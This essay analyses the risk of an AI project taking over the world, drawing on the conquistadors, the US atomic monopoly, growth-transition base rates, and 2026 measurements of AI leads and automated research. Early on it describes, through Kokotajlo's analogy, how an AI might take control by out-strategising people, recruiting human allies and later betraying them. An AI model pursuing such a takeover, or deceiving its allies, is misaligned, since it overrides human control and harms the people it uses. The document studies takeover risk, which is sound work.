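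Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons explain all this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 trained local warriors and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also had more experience of invading unfamiliar places, and used it to choose allies, take hostages and judge when they could break a promise. An AI might get a similar advantage from being somewhat better than people at strategy and persuasion, even without an astonishing new weapon.

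The most common objection concerns disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population before the final siege. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the previous Inca emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that disease also struck Cortés's allies and played no part in Afonso's success. Even if an epidemic had killed nine-tenths of the Incas, Pizarro's force would still have been outnumbered thousands to one. But epidemics also kill rulers and commanders, and a state that has lost its leadership may be much weaker than one would expect from its remaining population.

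Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. About 99% of the army that took Tenochtitlán was indigenous, so this was largely a war between Mexican peoples that left the Spanish in power. Kokotajlo can fairly reply that winning over those allies was the skill that mattered. An AI project could also recruit people who expected to benefit, and betray them later. But governments today have studied these conquests, while the Aztecs had no earlier example to learn from.

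Kokotajlo also says that the conquerors had few failures, which is too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to rival traders. The successes are still striking, but we cannot infer from them how often such attempts succeed.

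Finally, none of the three men kept control of what he took. The Spanish crown removed Cortés as governor, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso. Spain and Portugal held the conquests with officials, settlers and reinforcements. The campaigns are therefore better evidence that a small force can win territory for a state than that it can rule independently. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading more history has not changed his overall view.

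### Four years with the only atomic bombs

After the Second World War, the United States produced around 30% of world output. It was also the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It gained great influence but did not rule the world. The Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, despite the American monopoly on atomic bombs.

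One reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, and few aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe.

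American leaders also did not try to conquer the world. They sent most of their soldiers home, and in 1946 they proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. A few public figures argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union while the U.S. nuclear monopoly lasted. We can't know what a more ruthless government would have achieved, so this case is only moderate evidence that such a lead is not decisive.

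The American nuclear stockpile grew nineteenfold between 1946 and 1949, and was becoming much more dangerous just as the American monopoly ended. If AI let a leader build weapons faster, that leader could go from a few weapons to a decisive number before anyone else had one.

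## How much three transitions can prove

No state or company has ever taken over the world. How much that should reassure us about AI depends partly on how many separate tests there have been. For Hanson's argument, the tests are past growth transitions, and there have been about three: the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

### Counting the cases

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a chance from a short record. If something has happened s times in n trials, and we began with no idea how common it was, the chance that it happens next time is

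(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before seeing any cases. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds only half of each, so the real cases count for more. In the table, a capture means that one group ended up with most of the gains.

| Cases counted | Captures | Laplace | Jeffreys |
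|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 0 of 2 | 25% | 17% |
| Humans, farming and industry | 0 of 3 | 20% | 12.5% |
| The same three, with the human species as a captor | 1 of 3 | 40% | 37.5% |

None of these figures is close to 1%. Laplace's rule would give less than 1% only after 99 transitions without a capture, and the Jeffreys prior only after 50. Three cases can't rule out a high rate either. If half of all growth transitions ended in capture, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing none in three transitions.

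Both methods start from a 50% chance, which seems too high for something as specific as one project taking over the world. It is easy to try other starting points. Let p be the estimate someone would make by reasoning from causes alone, and let w be the number of past cases they think that reasoning is worth. After n cases without a capture, their estimate becomes

p × w / (w + n)

Laplace's rule is the version with p = 50% and w = 2. The next table shows how three transitions without a capture change other starting estimates.

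| Estimate from causes alone | After three cases, if w = 1 | After three cases, if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 43% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 78% |

The record matters a lot to people who put little trust in their own theory, but its effect shrinks to almost nothing as that trust grows. Anyone whose estimate ends up below 1% must also have started low, below 2.5% if w = 2.

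Hanson's estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover by hand-coded AI must therefore come mostly from his views about innovation, leaks and trade. He seems to agree, since he calls the growth record a weak starting point in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He also told AI Impacts what evidence could change his view of intelligence, and that evidence is about causes too.

### Counting years instead

Counting years gives a lower number, but Laplace's rule then treats each year as a separate test, which it is not. States have existed for about 5,000 years and none has taken over the world, so the rule gives a chance of 0.02% for the next year. But if Rome did not rule the world in AD 100, it was almost certain not to rule it in AD 101 either. Most of those years also fell outside any growth transition, so they provide very little evidence about the risk during one.

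A fairer way to get more cases from the record is to count separate bids for dominance within the industrial period. A generous list might include Napoleon's France, Britain after 1815, Germany in each world war, and the United States while it had the only atomic bombs. With the two earlier transitions, that makes seven cases without a takeover, and Laplace's rule gives an 11% chance of one in the next case. The extra cases help a little, but several of these states were not trying to take over the world.

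### A trend through three points

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson also relies on a trend he sees of first movers gaining less with each transition. That trend would make capture less likely in the next transition than in the average past one. But if the sizes of the three gains were unrelated to when they happened, they would still come out in descending order one time in six. For farming and industry alone, the chance is one in two.

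The three gains are also hard to put on one scale, because the best evidence is ancestry for humans and farmers but output for industry. Even with a common scale, three points provide almost no information about the error of a straight line fitted to them. The usual 95% confidence interval for the slope extends about 12.7 standard errors on either side, compared with about two in a large sample. A commenter under *The Weak Inside View* similarly objected to extrapolating from four data points, some of them millions of years old.

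Hanson's growth forecasts show how much the choice of formula can matter. His plain sum and his CES version fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, yet their forecasts of the next doubling time differ by a factor of up to 160. Hanson also tested both on data up to 1900. The plain sum gave a forecast of 35-fold growth in world output over the next century, and the CES version gave 22-fold. The actual figure in his data was 37-fold, so the CES version, which he prefers, did worse.

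Three transitions are too few to be much evidence by themselves that a trend will continue, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the explanation for the trend. If leaks and trade have limited first movers more with each transition, and would also limit an AI project, the trend should continue.

### How good the data are

All this assumes that the three transitions were distinct events. The evidence for that comes largely from estimates of ancient population, and Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found that many of these are close to guesswork. A widely used series of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

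Different authors' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, which makes them look more reliable than they are. David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, points out that the authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. His 2020 paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses margins of error from a database built for climate research: 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

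Roodman also found what is probably a mistake in one of the figures behind Hanson's foraging mode. Hanson took his population estimate of half a million for about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Multiplying Weiss's figures for land area and population density gives 9.65 million, more than twice the 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BC. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error.

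Hanson's starting figure of about 10,000 people two million years ago is a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which people today descend. Many more people may have been alive. If there were 100,000, the population doubled about every 370,000 years under foraging instead of every 224,000, and farming made growth about 400 times faster instead of 250.

These errors hardly affect conclusions about who gained. The villages that carried farming across Europe had no common ruler, whatever the population was in 5000 BC. The errors matter more when we convert past leads into doublings or judge whether farming and industry were the same kind of event.

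### One accelerating curve

The main alternative to separate modes is a single curve that gets steadily steeper. The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard explanation in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea at once, and better techniques feed more people, who have more ideas. Roodman's version, leaving out random shocks and depreciation, is

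growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is the size of the world economy, s is a constant and B measures how much size speeds up growth. If B is zero, growth is steady, as it is within one of Hanson's modes. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. Kremer's population figures gave a B of about 1, so that each doubling took half as long as the last. Roodman used world output since 10,000 BC and got 0.55, so that each doubling took about two-thirds as long.

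Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind, and it fitted much worse than his modes, with an average error of 10%. But each version of Hanson's own model has eight adjustable numbers, while Roodman's has four and allows for random shocks. When Roodman simulated his model forward from 10,000 BC, most of the later historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated outcomes. Moving all the ancient figures up or down by their margins of error changes the results only slightly.

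Roodman's model still fits the last two centuries poorly. Growth was surprisingly fast from 1820 to 1913 and has been surprisingly slow since 1960. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, which Roodman treats as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an earlier curve of the same type to 2,000 years of population estimates. It wrongly predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive.

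Growth may have slowed because richer families began having fewer children, which broke part of Kremer's loop. Davidson argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that if ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs a growing population, so we shouldn't be surprised that growth stopped speeding up. AI could restore the loop if output could buy more artificial researchers.

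### Jumps or a smooth curve?

Garfinkel thinks the evidence supports a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it supports a smooth curve. When he fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, he got a value of B between about −0.2 and 0.5, so growth may not have been speeding up before then. He puts little weight on this result because the data are poor.

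He gives more weight to the findings of economic historians, who mostly describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past, with new sources of energy and a much larger role for science. It also began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had perhaps 30 times as many people. If population were the main factor, it would more likely have begun in China.

In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up during the farming era. But Christiano accepted that this conclusion depends heavily on the population figure for AD 1. If the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over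 the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

Christiano also objected that a model with two jumps needs more assumptions than a smooth curve. He found a break at farming more plausible than a break at industry, because farmed food could start as a tiny share of the total and then overtake wild food. Roodman was open to jumps but knew of no simple theory that produces them. Taken literally, Hanson's formula implies that industry was already growing, in some tiny form, two million years ago.

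Holden Karnofsky, who relied on the accelerating curve in his own writing about AI, calls it a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data in *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems about right, since the data are too weak to show whether there were three growth modes. A reader who accepts farming as a distinct transition but not industry, and leaves out the arrival of humans, has only one case. Laplace's rule then gives a 33% chance of capture.

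### What is left without separate modes

If growth has followed one curve, there are no transitions to count, and it is more natural to count doublings. By Roodman's figures, world output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, and no state or company has taken over the world. Laplace's rule then gives a 6% chance of a takeover during the next doubling, 24% over the next five and 38% over the next ten. These numbers are rough, since doublings aren't fully independent either, but they suggest that a period with many doublings would be riskier than one with few, even if the many doublings took only a couple of years.

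A single curve also makes an economy's size more important. With Roodman's B of 0.55, an economy twice as large as another would grow about 1.5 times as fast if the two shared no ideas. The larger economy would lose this advantage if they shared all their ideas, because both would draw on the same stock.

Kremer found a historical example that fits the idea that isolated groups diverge according to size, though the sample is again small. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500, the largest group, in Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania.

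A leader's chance of pulling ahead of others depends heavily on how quickly they learn what it knows, whether history had three growth modes or a single growth curve.

### History ran once

Chance could easily have changed when and where growth took off. Garfinkel notes that when Roodman reran his fitted model from 10,000 BC with different random shocks, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs. An industrial revolution at another time would probably have begun somewhere else.

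Britain's output rose about 2.5 times relative to everyone else's between 1760 and 1870. If the Industrial Revolution had begun instead in Song China, which may have produced around 30% of world output, the same rise would have taken China's share to about 52%. A country that large might have gained less on its rivals than Britain did, and producing half of world output is not the same as ruling the world. But the Industrial Revolution didn't lead to a takeover partly because the country that went first was small, and Laplace's rule leaves this out when it counts the case as zero takeovers.

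### Which past cases should count

AI belongs to many classes of event, and the estimated chance of a takeover depends on which class we use. None of two dozen technologies that changed the world, from writing to electricity, led to a takeover, so Laplace's rule gives 4%. The same rule gives 75% if we use Yudkowsky's two precedents, the first replicator and the human mind, which both count as takeovers.

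Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions has some version of it, though some treat it as a flaw in the theory that probabilities are frequencies. His partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of a takeover given a growth transition and the chance of one given a new kind of mind are then different quantities, and neither has to be the true one. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which of them we should act on.

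The choice is harder to discuss because people use "outside view" for several methods. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"* lists some of them, including comparing cases with a reference class, extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting strange conclusions. Evidence for one method isn't evidence for the others, so Kokotajlo suggests dropping the term and naming the method. Hanson's case combines a base rate, a trend and a preference for concepts that economists have already tested. The studies of late kitchens and overdue projects support only the use of a base rate, and they drew on many more than three cases.

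The outside view needs a record of similar cases to work well, as its best-known defence shows. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) describes a team, which Kahneman had belonged to, that was writing a school curriculum. Everyone on the team expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. When then asked about similar teams, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own forecast, and the team ended up taking eight years.

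The 2003 article *Delusions of Success* says that the outside view helps most when a company tries something it has never done before, because its planners are then likely to be most optimistic. So AI's newness alone is not a good reason to dismiss past cases. But a company building its first factory of a new type can look up how hundreds of other new factories turned out, while a forecast about AI has only three past growth transitions to draw on.

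The curriculum team had a fairly large class of similar projects to compare with and a well-known bias to correct. For AI takeover, we have three disputed cases, and it is less clear which way people are likely to be biased. Hanson suspects that people who spend years on a detailed disaster scenario may find it too believable. But people may also dismiss an event because nothing like it has happened to them.

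Roodman thinks an outside view is valuable mainly because it makes people re-examine what they believe for other reasons. Three transitions can do that, and they are a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of a takeover on theoretical grounds alone. But a few years of direct measurements of how far ahead the leading AI developers are, and how quickly others catch up, could reasonably outweigh three cases.

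## How long AI leads last, and how fast the leader can use them

A leader's gain depends on the length of its head start divided by its doubling time. A project that starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every month would complete six doublings during a six-month lead and end up with about 39% of the total, assuming nobody else grew in the meantime. If its output doubled every 15 years instead, its share would rise only to 1.02%.

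Hanson expects the ratio to stay small because he supposes leads shrink as growth speeds up. Both parts of the ratio can now be measured for AI, but only roughly.

### The leading developers

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that five models from three companies were within three points of one another in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Epoch AI estimates that the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three points is about two and a half months of progress.

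Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its score of 174 was five points above the previous record, or more than four months of progress at the usual pace. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026) put the two together at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The lead had lasted about eight days. In that time, a project that started with 1% of world output would have to double its output every 29 hours to reach half.

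Other tests rank the two models differently. Fable 5.2 is narrowly ahead in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on the benchmark of commercially valuable work in Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

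OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days, since training such a model takes months. The two companies were developing similar models at the same time, much as Hanson expected rival emulation projects to do, so better secrecy would not have given Anthropic a much longer lead. But release dates don't show when each company first had its model, and a company that didn't release its best system could be further ahead than public tests suggest.

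### China and the United States

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. In Epoch AI figures that run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Estimates for 2026 fall on both sides of that average. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) thought the gap might reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop rivals from training on American models (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

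Some analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage can't be used in the ratio because it doesn't show how long the follower needs to catch up. It can also make the gap look trivial. If one model gets 97% of answers right and another gets 94%, the difference is about 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

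Even a gap measured in months depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that new models arrive in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. In October, GLM-5.3 was therefore about seven months behind when compared with GPT-5.4 and six when compared with GPT-5.5. The two estimates can be much further apart when leading models come out less often.

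### Models that anyone can run

The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run the model. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one therefore limits how far a leader can get ahead of everyone else who has the computers.

In 2025 Epoch AI put this gap at three months, or seven points on its index. For the period since January 2026, it found a gap of four months, or eight points. The figures in months and points don't quite match, since eight points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The gap also depends on the task. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

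Developers can tune their models to public tests, which may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that estimate, a four-month gap on public tests could be seven or eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that may serve a slightly worse version.

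The next table applies these leads to a project that starts with 1% of world output, again with everyone else standing still.

| Measured lead | Share if output doubles every 15 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days (Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 4 months (closed models over open-weight) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 7 months (United States over China, average) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 56% |
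| 14 months (United States over China, longest) | 1.1% | 2.2% | 20% | 99% |

A lead of a few months is nearly worthless to a company unless its output doubles in much less than a year. A country doesn't need to grow as fast, because it starts with a larger share of world output. The United States produces a quarter of world output at market prices, so it would reach half during a seven-month lead if its output doubled every four and a half months.

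These figures give little support to the idea that leads are already shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the open-weight gap has widened from three months to four since October 2025. AI research seems to have sped up over that period, so the gap should have narrowed if a lead lasted a fixed fraction of the time that a given amount of progress takes. But the change is small and rests on only a few models. And Hanson's rule is about economic growth, which has hardly changed yet. The longer-term trend clearly supports his rule, since personal computers took about 15 years to reach the average country and a rival can now match a leading AI model within months.

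### How the know-how gets out

Reading published research is the easiest way to learn from a rival. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied American training techniques and improved on them. Employees also take what they know with them when they change jobs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer say Chinese AI ability comes partly from researchers who return to China, from espionage, and from buying the practice tasks that American developers use in training.

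Davidson's example, training a model on a rival's answers, is called distillation. The imitator doesn't need to know how the leader's model works, and it avoids much of the trial and error that the leader went through. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency gains. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention, because it probably contributes a lot and would be relatively easy to limit.

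Someone who stole the leader's weights would get more than an imitator can get by distillation, because they could run the complete model without paying to train it. They would still need chips to run it. The weights file also doesn't contain the leader's methods and data, which they would need to build the next model.

A developer that has trained one very good AI researcher can also easily copy it, and can run as many copies as its chips allow. A rival that steals the model gets one that is equally good, but can run fewer copies if it has fewer chips. If the leader can run ten million copies and the thief has a tenth as many chips, the thief can run one million. According to estimates reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the world's chips could soon support up to nearly 2 billion AI agents if the agents used cheap models.

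Cheaper computing also helps both the leader and its followers. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol scores about as well as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. A follower that learned the same methods could afford what only the leader could afford a few months earlier, while the leader could run about six times as many copies on its existing chips.

### What holds copying back

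Competitors can't distil a model they can't use, and AI companies have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. They can use these models for research before releasing them, or never release them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one counts its internal models. If so, public rankings leave out the part of the lead that matters most for building the next model.

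Companies also withhold information about their methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up its research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading company thinks it has secrets that could help its rivals. Hanson's argument depends on such secrets being small or short-lived.

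Chips are harder to copy than software. American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips, but some still get through. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart's newsletter. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. The same newsletter cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

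The measured gap between China and the United States may be a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders changed their behaviour. tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If much of Chinese progress comes from American models, followers might slow down too once they had nothing new to learn from. Such dependence would also make a secretive leader more dangerous. If a company stopped selling its best models just as its lead became valuable, followers that had relied on distilling them could fall behind quickly.

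So far, some leaders have been willing to delay their own work. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, several times longer than Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How much of the research AI does

If AI speeds up AI research, more progress happens in the same number of months. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

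The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated that type was. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did no type of task entirely by itself, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

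The main weakness is that Claude graded its own contribution. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead.

Anthropic gives more direct measurements in *When AI builds itself*. In one test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about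 a week. However, people still mostly decide what to work on, and in this experiment they chose both the problem and the scoring. The agents' solution also didn't carry over well to full-size models.

### Does the research go faster?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

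The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's two possible explanations, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

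Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In a public report in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

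Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling the researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. If each has contributed half of past progress and the growth of computing power doesn't change, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods also takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

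pace of efficiency gains ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the pace with the same computers, researchers would have to get nine times as much done. Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up in efficiency, which gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten times because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

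Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times faster would double overall progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Those staff reports are also doubtful, since METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording.

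The square root in Cotra's model matters for takeover because it limits what copied researchers can achieve without more computers. Ten times the research labour makes efficiency improve only about three times as fast, whereas in Shulman's simple equation it made knowledge grow ten times as fast. A follower with as many computers as the leader but a tenth of its research labour would therefore improve efficiency about a third as fast. The leader would gain much more if it could also buy up the computers.

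### Google's experience and the new forecasts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's strong score to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

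Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the change came late in the year, or if he was counting ordinary help with coding. He gave no figure to compare with the October report, which is better evidence for the period it covers.

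If Anthropic's research had doubled in speed while Google's had not sped up, Anthropic's lead over Google would grow every year by a year of progress at the old pace. The public scores show no such growth. Mantell and Stewart describe Google as closer to the top in October than at any time since February. Google may have made up the difference with computing power, or Anthropic's gains may be mostly in models it has not released.

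In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast shouldn't count as separate confirmation of METR's finding. The forecast also doesn't cover how many companies will have such AI.

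Even the basic trend is open to dispute. Epoch AI's trend for public models is a straight line, rising 14 points a year with no acceleration. Fable 5.2 was above that line, but one model isn't enough to establish a faster trend.

### Revenue is growing fast, output is not

Research progress becomes economic power only when it raises output. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Its doubling time has fallen from about seven months to four. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

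Anthropic can't keep growing tenfold a year for long. Three more years at that rate would take its revenue from the $16.3 billion in its share filing to more than $16 trillion, or 13% of today's world output. A small company can grow this fast by winning customers, but a large one can do so only if the economy around it grows too. Much of the revenue also goes to chip makers and data centre owners, so it overstates what the company itself produces.

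The wider economy is still growing at an ordinary pace. Axios reported that American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of spending on data centres. At that rate, output would double in about 16 years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour worked was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

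One reason may be that even the best models can't yet replace most office workers. Epoch AI gave leading models realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and no model reliably met the standard it expects of employees. The models did best on well-defined tasks. This is consistent with AI helping AI research, where computers can often check results automatically, much more than it helps the economy as a whole.

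### How fast machines could make machines

A leader with far better AI would still need factories, power stations and robots to produce most of the world's goods. How quickly these can multiply depends on how much new capital each unit of existing capital can produce. Let K be the value of the capital, Y its yearly output and s the share of output that goes into building more capital. Ignoring wear,

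doubling time ≈ 0.69 × K / (s × Y)

The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital and produces about $125 trillion a year. If people put all of that output into new capital, the stock would double in 2.2 years. The table shows how much more the same capital would have to produce for the stock to double faster.

| Doubling time | Yearly output needed from $400 trillion of capital | Compared with today |
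|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | $125 trillion | The same |
| 1 year | $277 trillion | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | $1,109 trillion | 9 times |
| 1 month | $3,327 trillion | 27 times |

Forethought's estimate of a one-year doubling time soon after AI matches human abilities therefore looks possible but hard to achieve. AI workers could run machines day and night and organise them better. A leader could also choose machines that pay for themselves quickly and leave out roads and office buildings. This is how Hanson can expect an automated factory to double in a few months. Forethought thinks that physical capital could double in weeks with the best possible technology. Nobody has shown that mines, chip plants and power grids could grow that fast.

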